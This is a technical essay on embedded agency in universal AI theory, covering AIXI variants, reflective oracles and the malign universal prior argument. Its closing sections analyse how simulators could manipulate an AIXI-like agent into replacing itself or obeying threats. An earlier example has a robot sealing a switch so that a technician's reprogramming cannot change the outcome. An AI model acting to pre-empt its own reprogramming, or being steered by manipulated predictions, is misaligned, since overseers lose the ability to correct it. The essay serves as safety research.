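Orseau and Ring remove the boundary between agent and environment. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) instead lets an analyst draw any number of boundaries. A Cartesian frame consists of a set A of options for the agent, a set E of possible states of the environment, and a function that assigns a possible world to each pair of an option and a state.

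Suppose the robot in the coloured room is blind. Its options are "left" and "right", and the environment can be "red" or "green", so there are four possible worlds. If the robot can see, it has four options, because it can also choose its hand based on the colour in two ways. A third frame over the same four worlds makes the painter the agent and the robot part of the environment.

*Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant's first post on the subject, derives what the agent sees from the agent's options, because the frame doesn't list it. The robot can observe the colour if, for any two of its options, it also has an option that follows the first in red rooms and the second in green rooms. The robot that can see meets this condition, and the blind one doesn't. Frames can also include worlds where the agent never exists. If the factory might never build the robot, the robot can't guarantee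 that its left hand goes up, only that it goes up if the robot exists.

Garrabrant's post studies what the agent could do, rather than what it does or should do. A frame contains no probabilities and no rule for learning from evidence. An analyst can use frames to compare the robot's position with the painter's, but the robot can't use them to work out from its camera which world it is in, or which of that world's many possible agents it is.

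## Universal agents that predict their own actions

Orseau and Ring removed the agent's input and output channels. The proposals below make a smaller change to AIXI, which treats its actions as inputs from outside the world it models. They keep AIXI's alternating record of actions and percepts, but the agent predicts both. In most of them, a single hypothesis covers the agent's percepts and its actions.

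### Actions as evidence

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* calls such a hypothesis a universe. Whereas an environment gives probabilities only for percepts, a universe λ assigns a probability to the whole record of actions and percepts. If h is the history so far and ρ is the weighted average of all the universes, the agent updates its beliefs w twice in each cycle, after its own action a and again after the percept e:

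w(λ | ha) = w(λ | h) · λ(a | h) / ρ(a | h)

w(λ | hae) = w(λ | ha) · λ(e | ha) / ρ(e | ha)

AIXI makes only the second kind of update.

Imagine a robot at a fork in a corridor, with two equally likely universes. In the first, the robot goes left with probability 0.9, and it finds a charger with probability 0.9 whichever way it goes. In the second, both probabilities are 0.1. The robot goes left. An embedded agent now gives the first universe a probability of

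(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9,

while an agent that updates only on percepts stays at 0.5. The embedded agent expects a charger with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and the ordinary agent with probability 0.5.

The robot's direction doesn't affect its chance of finding a charger in either universe, so the ordinary agent is indifferent between left and right. An embedded agent that wants a charger will still go left, because it follows evidential decision theory and estimates its chance of finding one at 0.82 if it goes left and 0.18 if it goes right.

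Going left for this reason looks like superstition if the link between direction and charger is a coincidence. It makes more sense if a second robot with the same program decided where to put the chargers. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* defends the method with cases like the second one, since AI systems built from the same base model, or animals that share genes, tend to act alike. But neither universe in the example describes this agent correctly, because both give it some chance of going right and it always goes left. The agent can learn from its own actions only as well as its hypotheses describe it, so it matters whether any of them describes it correctly.

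### Joint AIXI

The most direct way to build such an agent is to apply Solomonoff's predictor to the agent's whole record, including its actions. Wyeth and Hutter analysed the result, which they call joint AIXI, in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. In the post announcing the paper, Wyeth wrote that people commonly assume AIXI can't work as an embedded agent, but that a search had found no solid formal proof.

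Let ξ_U be Solomonoff's mixture over sequences that alternate between actions and percepts, and let w_ν be the prior weight of hypothesis ν. Joint AIXI predicts the next percept with

ξ_U(e_t | h a_t) = Σ_ν w_ν · ν(h a_t e_t) / Σ_ν w_ν · ν(h a_t),

and it follows the policy with the highest expected reward under these predictions. A hypothesis that gave the action a_t a high probability gains weight when the agent takes that action, as the first universe did at the fork.

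Solomonoff's guarantee doesn't cover this predictor. The guarantee assumes that the stream comes from one of the predictor's hypotheses, or at least from something equally easy to compute. Joint AIXI's choices are harder to compute than anything its hypotheses can produce, so Wyeth and Hutter consider the worst case, in which an adversary picks the actions.

They test it on a trivial environment where each percept is a one-bit reward that copies the agent's last action. They prove that for some infinite sequence of actions, the probability the joint predictor gives to the true percepts up to time t, given the actions, tends to 0 as t grows. AIXI's own mixture can't fail like this, because the probability it gives to those percepts is always at least its prior weight on the copying environment. The proof relies on a theorem by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, which shows that Solomonoff's predictor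 can fail to learn that every second bit repeats the bit before it. This failure happens only on sequences that no program can print.

A simple repair is to normalize the predictor's probabilities for the next symbol, dividing each by their total so that they add up to 1. Wyeth and Hutter prove that if the environment is deterministic and never stops producing percepts, the normalized probability of the correct next percept tends to 1, whatever the actions are.

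Together, the two theorems show that the original predictor's mistake is to keep returning to a substantial probability that no further percept will arrive. It can't be confusing 0 with 1 in the long run, because in the copying environment its normalized version becomes almost certain of the right bit. For example, if the original gives the correct bit a probability of 0.6 and the wrong bit 0.001, with 0.399 missing, normalization raises the correct bit's probability to 0.6/0.601, or about 0.998. If we read the missing probability as a chance of death, as Martin and colleagues did, the predictor keeps returning to a substantial chance of dying in a world that contains no dangers.

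Nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever make this mistake when it picks its own actions. Its policy may never produce an adversarial sequence, so the theorem doesn't show that it behaves badly. Nobody has proved that it learns to behave well in reasonable environments, either. It is also unknown whether normalization helps when the environment involves chance, though Wyeth and Hutter think it probably doesn't. They conclude that these difficulties justify Hutter's original decision to treat actions as inputs.

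### Reflective oracles

Joint AIXI's difficulties start with the fact that the agent isn't among its own hypotheses. Adding the agent to them isn't enough, because changing its hypotheses also changes its best policy.

The problem is clearest with two agents. Agent 1 considers a set of policies that agent 2 might follow and works out its best response. Agent 2 does the same, but agent 1's policy isn't in its set. Adding that policy changes agent 2's best response, which may then no longer be in agent 1's set. Adding the new response there changes agent 1's policy in turn. Game theorists call this the grain of truth problem, because each agent's beliefs must give some probability to the other's true policy. A solution needs a set of policies that contains the agents' best responses to that set.

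In 2015, Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced the reflective oracle, a tool for building such sets. The best-known kind of oracle determines whether an ordinary program will halt, which no program can compute in general. It doesn't cover programs that use the oracle themselves. Those require a stronger oracle, programs that use the stronger oracle require a still stronger one, and so on without end. A reflective oracle covers programs that use that same oracle. Each query has the form "Does program T output 1 on input x with a probability greater than p?"

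A program can ask the oracle about its own output without contradiction, because the oracle can sometimes answer at random. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that asks the oracle which of two outputs, 0 or 1, the program is more likely to produce, and then produces the other one. If the oracle always gave the same answer, it would be wrong, because the program would always do the opposite. If the oracle instead answers 0 or 1 with equal probability, the program outputs each half the time. Neither output is then more likely, and this is the only case in which the definition allows a random answer.

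Let λ_T(1 | x) be the probability that T outputs 1 on x, and λ_T(0 | x) the probability that it outputs 0. An oracle is reflective if for every T and x there is a number q with

λ_T(1 | x) ≤ q ≤ 1 − λ_T(0 | x),

such that the oracle says yes whenever p < q and no whenever p > q. If p = q, it may answer at random. When T always produces an output, the two limits coincide and q is the true probability. If T outputs 1 with probability 0.5, outputs 0 with probability 0.2 and otherwise runs forever, q can be anything from 0.5 to 0.8. The oracle thus divides the missing probability between the two outputs, and nothing in the definition says how. An agent that relies on a reflective oracle can't read the shortfall as a chance of death, because there is no shortfall left.

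A program can find q by repeatedly halving the range of possible values, so ten queries narrow it down to within 1/1,024. It never has to run T. Two robots can therefore predict each other without the regress in which the first simulates the second simulating the first. (Infra-Bayesian physicalism avoids that regress differently, by leaving the agent completely uncertain about its own program's outputs.)

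Reflective AIXI widens AIXI's set of hypotheses to every environment that a program with access to the oracle can produce. Such a program can also compute the weighted mixture of these environments and an optimal policy for that mixture, so reflective AIXI's hypotheses include a world that contains reflective AIXI. Soares's bounded predictor had no hypothesis that included itself, and it gave its own existence a probability of zero.

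The original proof that reflective oracles exist gave no method for constructing one. In 2016, Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein proved that at least one reflective oracle is limit-computable, meaning that an ordinary program can approximate its answers with a series of guesses that converge on the right values. The program's output doesn't show how close any guess is. Exact AIXI isn't limit-computable, so reflective AIXI is in one sense easier to compute, even though its hypotheses are richer. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter call reflective AIXI an "excellent (and perhaps underappreciated)" approach, mainly for this reason.

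Wyeth and colleagues extended the 2016 result. Their oracles handle programs whose outputs come from any finite set of symbols, not just 0 and 1, which suits agents with several actions and percepts. Their main theorem gives limit-computable strategies for games with several players. In any computable game, and for any ε above zero, the probability that a given player is within ε of its best response tends to 1. The players don't need to know the rules or one another's strategies. They use Thompson sampling, which means that they draw a hypothesis at random from their current beliefs and act for a while as if it were true. Without that random exploration, a player might never discover that it was wrong, as can happen to AIXI with a bad prior.

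The oracle solves self-reference by returning an answer about T in one step, even if T is far larger and slower than the program that calls the oracle. A cheap household robot with this oracle could predict a supercomputer, and it would gain nothing from a faster processor. Wyeth and Hutter consider this the main serious limitation of reflective AIXI, because it is unclear how such an agent would treat improvements to itself. Limit-computability doesn't fix this, because it puts no bound on how long the approximation takes.

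### Self-AIXI

AIXI works out its best action by planning every later action too. In 2023, Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed a variant that predicts its later actions instead. Self-AIXI has two separate mixtures, ξ over environments and ζ over policies that it might be following. In each cycle, it chooses the action a with the highest value of

Q(h, a) = the expected total reward if it takes a now, ζ predicts its later actions and ξ predicts the percepts.

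As the agent's history grows, ζ can learn to predict that the agent will keep taking the action that looks best. The agent's one-step choices then come to reflect plans that it never worked out explicitly. Catt and colleagues proved that under certain assumptions, Self-AIXI's behaviour converges to AIXI's. One assumption was that ζ gives some weight to Self-AIXI's actual policy, but they didn't show that a suitable mixture with this property exists. Wyeth and colleagues filled this gap with reflective oracles, as did *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*.

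Self-AIXI can choose badly even when the correct policy is among its hypotheses. For example, a robot can enter one of two rooms. The left room gives a reward of 0.6. The right room has two buttons, one worth 1 and the other worth 0. AIXI plans both steps, so it goes right and presses the good button. Self-AIXI instead uses ζ to predict what it would do in the right room. If ζ gives it only a 0.5 chance of pressing the good button, it values the right room at 0.5 and goes left. It would have pressed the good button every time, but it never enters the right room, so it never sees itself do so.

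A sensible robot might learn this from other rooms where it has chosen well, but *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that such learning can fail. For any fixed number of planning steps, there is a universal machine and a computable environment for which the agent never converges to its best response, even though its hypotheses include the truth. This refuted a conjecture by Catt and colleagues that only exotic hypothesis classes would prevent convergence. More planning steps would help in the two rooms, but the same problem can arise again if the buttons are at the end of a longer corridor.

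Self-AIXI also keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the world. At the fork with the chargers, going left would change its beliefs about which policy it follows, but its estimate for the charger would stay at 0.5. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* therefore classifies it as decoupled from its environment, even though it models itself.

### Embedded Bayesian agents

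The agents that *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* puts forward have a single mixture ρ over universes and update it on actions and percepts alike. An agent that must choose an action can't simply follow ρ, since ρ predicts what the agent will do and doesn't recommend anything. The solution is to replace ρ's predictions of the agent's actions with a policy π and keep its predictions of percepts:

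ρ^π(a₁e₁…a_te_t) = Π_k π(a_k | h_k) · ρ(e_k | h_k a_k).

Here h_k is the history before step k. An embedded best response is a policy π that maximises the expected reward under ρ^π. This definition requires ρ to give every possible history nonzero probability, because otherwise the agent could not predict what follows actions it considered impossible. A single universe that produces everything at random is enough to ensure this.

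The main theorem about prediction is that if ρ gives positive weight to the true universe, its predictions of both percepts and actions converge to the truth with probability 1. The true universe includes the agent's own planning method and prior beliefs, so changing the prior also changes the truth that the agent has to learn. The hypotheses must therefore include universes containing agents that use those same hypotheses.

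*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* meets this requirement in two ways. The first uses reflective oracles and allows fully optimal planning. The second uses a new oracle, the reflective universal inductor, which answers whether the mixture ρ gives the next bit b a probability greater than p after a history h. The universes in the mixture can query this oracle, so ρ predicts worlds whose inhabitants are themselves consulting ρ. Such an oracle provably exists. It leaves the probability of programs that never produce an output unassigned, and this missing probability can represent a universe that ends along with the agent. However, all agents that use the oracle must share one prior, and they can make only a limited number of queries for each action. They can therefore only approximate the best response, although the approximation can become arbitrarily close over time.

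#### Playing against a copy

These agents differ most from AIXI when they meet others like themselves. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. An agent that treats its opponent's move as independent of its own always defects in a single round.

Suppose an embedded agent thinks its opponent has exactly the same policy with probability 0.6, and otherwise has a policy drawn independently from the same prior. Half of that prior's weight is on policies that start by cooperating. If the agent cooperates, the opponent also cooperates with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, and the expected payoff is 1.6. If the agent defects, the opponent cooperates with probability 0.2, and the expected payoff is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4, so the agent cooperates.

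*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* works out what happens over many rounds when the agents care only about the next payoff and all the policies are deterministic. Let α be the initial probability that the policies are identical, and let m be the prior weight of the policies that fit an agent's moves so far. As long as the two have always made the same move, each cooperates if

α > m / (1 + m).

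At the start m is 1, so the agents cooperate only if α exceeds 0.5. With α at 0.2, they defect at first. But identical policies explain a run of matching moves better than independent ones do, so each round makes the agents more confident that they are alike. They switch permanently to cooperation once m falls below 0.25, and defect forever if it never does.

The value of α isn't arbitrary if the agent has a simplicity prior. Suppose the robot's policy takes 1,000 bits to describe and so does its environment, which contains another robot. If both robots run the same program, a description of the whole universe can state the program once and might need only 1,100 bits instead of 2,000. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that, whichever universal machine defines the prior, some policies and environments are linked in this way, with no upper limit on the strength of the link.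 This doesn't guarantee cooperation in any particular game, because α still depends on the universal machine.

When several such agents interact, they converge to a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is close to the best response to its own beliefs about the universe. The agents come to predict what actually happens, but their beliefs may still differ about what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. For example, one agent may keep defecting because it wrongly believes that its opponent wouldn't reciprocate cooperation.

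#### When the technician comes

Whether predicting its own actions helps an agent with the problem of the technician who replaces the robot's program overnight depends on how the agent plans. Suppose the robot must set a switch tomorrow, and receives a reward of 1 if the setting is correct and 0 otherwise. Tonight it can set the switch correctly and seal it, which reduces its reward by 0.1. It believes with probability 0.9 that the technician will install a program that sets the switch incorrectly.

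The embedded best response leaves the switch alone. Its plan is to set the switch correctly tomorrow, and in the formula for ρ^π, as in AIXI's, every later action follows the plan. Worse, the agent treats its correct action tomorrow as evidence that the technician never came. It expects a reward of 1 for leaving the switch alone and 0.9 for sealing it.

A one-step planner uses ρ to predict its later actions, as Self-AIXI uses ζ. It expects the switch to end up wrong with probability 0.9, so leaving the switch alone has an expected value of 0.1, and the planner seals it. An agent that trusts its self-model can foresee its own replacement, but it may also never enter the room with the two buttons.

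### The record is still given

All these agents can consider the hypothesis that something in the world produces their actions. Unlike AIXI's environment programs, a universe can simulate the robot's chip and output what the chip does, without overriding a wire or ignoring the agent's choice. With a suitable oracle, it can also describe exactly what the chip computes. Self-reference is therefore no longer a fundamental obstacle for an agent with unlimited computing power, but these theories don't explain how a small agent could reason in limited time about itself or a larger agent.

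But a universe in this sense is any source, physical or not, of one particular record, a₁e₁a₂e₂ and so on, written in a code that the designer fixed in advance. A program that predicts a real robot by simulating physics still needs a bridge rule, although the rule now reads the motor commands out of the simulated world instead of feeding them in. These theories don't explain how to find the robot among the simulated particles.

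The towel over the camera is therefore as much of a problem as before, and motor commands are now as easy to refer to as pixels. A clause that changes the fine-structure constant when the robot raises both hands is about as short as one about black pixels. If the robot has never raised both hands, its history contains no evidence against the clause.

Copies also remain a problem. These agents can reason about a copy, and even cooperate with it, but only as part of the world outside their own record. If two robots run the same program and have seen exactly the same things, the record fits both of them. Under the theory, the agent predicts how that record will continue without considering which robot the record belongs to.

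## Whether AIXI would learn physicalism from data

When AIXI or one of its variants predicts a robot's percepts by simulating physics, its hypothesis must include a bridge rule. This requirement would hardly matter if AIXI could learn the rule quickly or learn to reason as a physicalist, and a theorem about Solomonoff's prior seems to guarantee that it can.

### The argument from universality

Solomonoff's mixture M includes every computable probability distribution ν with a weight of about 2^−K(ν), where K(ν) is the description complexity of ν. For every string x, therefore,

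M(x) ≥ 2^−K(ν) · ν(x).

Mathematicians say that M dominates ν. A predictor that gives probability p to what happens has a log loss of −log₂ p bits, so taking logarithms shows that M's total log loss exceeds ν's by at most K(ν) bits, however long the string is. AIXI's mixture over environments has the same property, whatever actions AIXI takes.

Now let ν be the beliefs of a selfish physicalist agent. Kosoy and Appel accept that one can redescribe this agent as a Cartesian agent with a peculiar prior. If a program of c bits computes that prior, AIXI's total log loss is at most c bits more than the physicalist's. Let c be 8,000 bits, or about a kilobyte, and let the physicalist be certain of every bit and always right. Each time AIXI gives the correct bit a probability of only 1/1,024, it uses up 10 bits, so it can make at most 800 such mistakes. Since a camera delivers data quickly, a defender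 of AIXI can conclude that the choice of framework matters only for a moment at the start.

The inequality is a theorem, but the rest of the argument is less secure. Kosoy and Appel proved that one can translate a Cartesian environment into a physicalist hypothesis, but the argument depends on the opposite translation, which they state without proof. The theorem also compares M with single distributions, whereas a physicalist's belief is a set of distributions. And it guarantees only that AIXI will predict about as well as the physicalist. AIXI could go on using ordinary physics and a rule for reading the camera, as long as these predict the same frames.

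### Why the bound includes the agent's source code

Kosoy and Appel's main reply is that c is large. To compute what a physicalist expects to see, a program must find out where a universe runs G, so it must contain G. (If some hypotheses include several copies of the agent, it must also contain the agent's loss function.)

They add that an intelligent agent has long source code. A Cartesian version of their score for agents is minus the logarithm of the probability that a random policy does at least as well as the agent's own. A random policy drawn from a simplicity prior is the agent's own policy with a probability of at least about 2^−K(G), so the score can't be much higher than K(G). An agent that scores 50,000 therefore needs at least about 50,000 bits of source code, so a Cartesian agent that intelligent would start out giving physicalism a probability of about 2^−50,000 or less.

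The limit on the score follows from the definitions, but the claim that c must include G is argued rather than proved. Nobody has ruled out a shorter program that makes the same predictions without containing G. Kosoy and Appel acknowledge that the link between intelligence and program length also weakens when computing power is limited. For example, a short program that searches for a long time might outperform nearly every program that has to answer quickly. They suggest that the translation might then need a large simulated environment, which would bring a similar penalty, but they leave this for later work.

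For AIXI itself, c is infinite, because AIXI is uncomputable. Kosoy described a possible solution to Filan. If AIXI can use a computer that solves the halting problem, then AIXI is a short program for that computer, and a hypothesis can refer to it in a few bits. Some Cartesian agents with computers might therefore discover physicalism by themselves. Kosoy thinks this would reduce some of their problems, but that an agent would still benefit from starting out as a physicalist.

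Translating a Cartesian environment into a physicalist hypothesis also requires G, so an intelligent physicalist agent finds dualism very unlikely. Each kind of agent would be slow to learn that the other was right. We therefore can't use the length of G to decide which starting point is better, and the case for physicalism needs other support, such as the success of physical theories that give observers no special role. Kosoy and Appel also suggest measuring description length relative to G, so that a hypothesis can refer to G without including its description. For selfish agents, dualism and physicalism might then be roughly equivalent. This prior would refer to the agent that uses it, but they think a quine can probably handle this circularity.

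Besides G, a program that reasons as a physicalist needs a general rule for determining which programs a universe runs. *Does SI Disfavor Computationalism?* (2025), a post about Solomonoff induction and consciousness, examines an argument that any such rule would be long. According to the argument, the rule would have to interpret electrical components as logic gates, logic gates as machine code, and machine code as higher-level programs, whereas a bridge that reads experiences directly from the electromagnetic field would skip these layers. The post conjectures that a simple definition of running a program exists but might be uncomputable, in which case AIXI couldn't use it. The bridge transform is a candidate definition. It is short, at least for finite sets, but it takes the ties between programs and physics as given, and specifying those ties may take most of the bits.

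One reader's comment on the post suggests that a general rule would be worth its length if the same program kept moving to new kinds of hardware. If a special rule for reading each kind takes 2,000 bits, and the general rule and G together take 50,000, then the list of special rules is shorter for up to 24 kinds of hardware and longer for 26 or more. A robot that always runs on the same chip would give AIXI no such reason to adopt physicalism.

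### What a bit of error can cost

Even 50,000 bits is only about six kilobytes, which is very little data for a camera. Kosoy and Appel's case therefore also depends on the claim that a few bits of error can make an agent lose a great deal of reward.

Their password game shows how. Let the password have n binary digits, so that there are N = 2ⁿ possibilities, and let the agent consider them all equally likely. It tries them one by one and earns nothing until it succeeds. Before each try it predicts failure, usually with near certainty, and it is almost always right. If it succeeds on try m, the probability it gave to the whole series of results is

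(N − 1)/N × (N − 2)/(N − 1) × … × 1/(N − m + 1) = 1/N.

Its total log loss is therefore exactly n bits, whether it succeeds on the second try or the last. With a 40-digit password and one try per second, the average wait is about 2³⁹ seconds, or 17,000 years. Each extra digit adds one bit to the log loss and doubles the wait.

Other kinds of search have the same exponential slowdown. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) discusses a universal solver, a program that can solve any problem that a specialised program A can solve. It may take up to 2^ℓ(A) times as long as A, where ℓ(A) is the length of A in bits. For a 100-bit program, this factor is about 10³⁰. The factor shrinks with experience, because an agent can build new programs from parts of old ones. An agent that has learned to read one camera might therefore need few extra bits to read another.

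The password game proves that an agent can lose an enormous amount of reward even when its total error is small, but most wrong bridge rules, unlike wrong passwords, fail within a few frames. The remaining hypotheses are harder to tell apart because they predict the same thing for nearly every frame.

Suppose a false hypothesis has 2²⁰ times the weight of the true one. The two agree for a year and then disagree about what happens if the robot opens a certain valve. The robot trusts the false hypothesis and opens the valve. The mistake adds about 20 bits of log loss, well within the theorem's limit, but the damage may be permanent.

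As a precaution, the agent could act only when all the serious hypotheses agree. Kosoy and Appel compare this with KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning, in which a learner must either predict accurately or report that it doesn't know. But if the false hypothesis has a 500-bit advantage, the agent has to take seriously every hypothesis with at least 2^−500 of the leader's weight. These would include the towel hypothesis and countless others like it, and the agent would hardly ever act because they would rarely all agree.

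### Simulators who write the data somewhere convenient

A false hypothesis could get such an advantage from a short bridge rule. Paul Christiano described how in a 2016 blog post arguing that the universal prior, another name for Solomonoff's, may be "malign". Some very short programs run whole universes, and intelligent life may evolve in a few of them. The inhabitants might want to influence other universes where somebody uses the universal prior to make important decisions. They could work out what data that person is receiving and write the same data somewhere in their own universe that is easy to specify. A short program that runs their universe and reads that location would then predict the person's data correctly and gain weight. Once it had enough weight, the inhabitants could try to influence the person's decisions by changing the data they wrote next.

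As Mark Xu explains in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020), the program must specify an output channel as well as a universe. In the Game of Life, the channel might be one particular cell that the program reads at regular intervals. Kosoy's example is a simulation that stores its results in the simulators' equivalent of electron spins, which take far fewer bits to describe than a camera's pixels.

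The following lengths are purely illustrative:

| Hypothesis | Laws of physics | Bridge rule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot is in the real world | 1,000 bits | 2,000 bits | 3,000 bits |
| The robot is in a simulation | 1,200 bits | 200 bits | 1,400 bits |

The 1,600-bit difference makes the simulation 2^1,600 times more likely than the real world for AIXI, even though the simulation's laws are more complicated. If the bridge rules didn't count, the real world would be 2^200 times more likely than the simulation.

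The simulation's 200 bits also have to cover the choice of target. If the simulators copy a billion different data streams, the program needs about 30 bits to specify one of them. In Christiano's version, they copy streams in proportion to how much each matters to them, so an important stream takes fewer bits. Solomonoff's predictor has no equivalent of this selection. Jessica Taylor calls it an "anthropic update" in *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*, since the simulators can take into account that somebody is feeding the data into a predictor. In *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* (2025), Cole Wyeth contrasts this with a program that simulates the real world, which has to specify that its data come from a robot's camera rather than from a dust cloud or the inside of a star. Simulators who care only about decision-makers need no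 extra bits for most of the robot's location.

The danger is that the simulators control what AIXI expects. In the scenario Kosoy described to Filan, AIXI predicts a horrible future unless it replaces itself with a different program, and a wonderful future if it does. The prediction is false, but by the time AIXI could find this out, the replacement is already running. The simulators could also threaten AIXI with disaster if it ever deviates from a policy they choose. AIXI would never deviate, so it would never learn that the threat was empty.

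A commenter on Wyeth's post objected that Solomonoff's limit on errors should prevent this. Another replied that a malign hypothesis can predict correctly nearly all the time and make its one false prediction when it matters most. This is the same problem as in the example of the robot with the valve, except that here someone chooses when the error occurs.

### What changes without a bridge rule

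Kosoy and Appel claim only that malign hypotheses are no longer overwhelmingly likely compared with the true one. A stronger claim would depend on how long the simulators' laws are. In the example, the real world came out 2^200 times more likely because the simulators' laws took 200 bits more than ours. If their laws took 990 bits instead of 1,200, the simulation would be 1,024 times more likely than the real world even without bridge rules, and at 900 bits it would be 2^100 times more likely. Nothing in the theory guarantees that our laws are among the shortest that produce intelligent life.

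Simulators could gain a further advantage by running G on a machine whose relation to the laws of physics is easy to describe. A designer could also reintroduce a bridge rule to translate physical states into the things the agent values, but Kosoy and Appel note that simulators could exploit this rule as they exploit AIXI's.

They expect that an agent could defend itself with "consensus" algorithms, if the malign hypotheses aren't overwhelmingly likely. Such an agent might act only when every hypothesis with at least a millionth of the top hypothesis's weight agrees. If the simulation hypothesis is 1,024 times more likely than the real-world hypothesis, the real-world hypothesis still counts, and its disagreement can stop a dangerous action. If the simulation hypothesis is 2^100 times more likely, the agent ignores the real-world hypothesis, just as AIXI would.

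Taylor argues that simulations are a problem even for an inductor that knows it is part of the physical world. Aliens could build many such inductors, feed them the data that humans are likely to feed theirs, and then feed them a message of the aliens' choosing. Most inductors with that data would receive the aliens' message next, so the humans' inductor should expect to receive it too. The aliens could do this without simulating anything, by using real planets as "zoos" that resemble Earth until hidden nanobots intervene.

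Taylor's argument relies on counting inductors, but a physicalist agent doesn't count identical copies of itself, so a million zoos in which G receives the same data have no more influence on its choice than one. Even with one zoo, though, the universe runs G on the aliens' continuation as well as on the true one, so the agent still has to consider both. Taylor discusses giving more weight to inductors whose decisions affect more of the universe, but is pessimistic because designers would need to know in advance which regions matter. A commenter on the post replies that an agent with the right utility function would do this automatically, acting as if it were on the real Earth if its choices had the largest effects there. The commenter concedes that the problem remains if the agent learns its utility function by watching a human teacher, because the aliens can corrupt its predictions about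 the teacher.

### How strong the malign-prior argument is

Nobody has calculated the lengths on which the argument depends. Wyeth used to reject the argument, reasoning that if the universal prior gives serious weight to a simulation, we should too. Wyeth now accepts that the prior has a real flaw, because it assigns low probability to the predictor running on a computer. On this view, the argument resembles one for intelligent design, in which a dualist, surprised to be a thinking being rather than a rock, infers a creator who wanted thinking beings.

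Even so, Wyeth guesses that the universal prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'", because many conditions must all hold. The simulators' universe must have simple laws, and life must evolve there fairly early, since a very late moment may take many bits to specify. The simulators need vast computing power and a strong desire to influence universes they can never visit. If there are several such civilisations, they may have to coordinate. Our universe must be computable, and the predictor must be able to work out roughly what the simulators want.

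Wei Dai, in a reply that Wyeth quotes, gives a version of the argument that doesn't need a bridge that takes fewer bits to specify. Suppose the simulators have the same laws of physics as we do and build a trillion full-scale copies of our planet. If each copy takes about as many bits to specify as the original, their combined weight is about 2⁴⁰ times that of the original. Wyeth answers that the simulators must intervene at moments that take few bits to describe, and that such moments become rare, since fewer than 2,048 moments can have descriptions of at most 10 bits. As these moments pass without an intervention, the predictor should learn that it isn't in this kind of simulation, though Wyeth admits that this could take many years. Dai adds that the simulators could abandon each copy after intervening and restart from an untouched one, so that the combined weight never falls. A physicalist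 agent avoids the factor of a trillion, again because identical copies don't count.

*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024), by the blogger nostalgebraist, raises a more basic objection. It argues that the simulators live in a computable universe and the universal prior is uncomputable, so they can't simulate anyone who uses it. They could influence the prior, but they wouldn't know what influence they wanted. They can simulate and understand people who use a practical, computable approximation, but such an approximation would favour fast programs. A program that runs an entire universe before it produces any output is extremely slow, so the simulators couldn't influence the approximation. If they tried to simulate a universe whose predictor simulates theirs, their simulation would also always lag behind their own present.

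One commenter on that post replies that simulators can reason about a predictor without running it, just as an expert on a government panel of ten can guess how ministers will weigh the panel's advice without recreating the government. The commenter also defends idealised models in general, since computer scientists learn a lot about real programs from worst-case analysis. According to nostalgebraist, whether an idealised model is useful depends on whether the detail it neglects is minor. Physicists who ignored the thin layer of air next to an aeroplane's wing would get its flight badly wrong, and the gap between the universal prior and its approximations may be just as important.

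David Matolcsi (2024), in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, thinks the conclusion depends little on Solomonoff's prior and derives it from a more general argument. If Matolcsi is right, eliminating the complexity penalty for bridge rules removes one advantage of simulation hypotheses, but an agent with a quite different prior could still be persuaded that it lives in a simulation.
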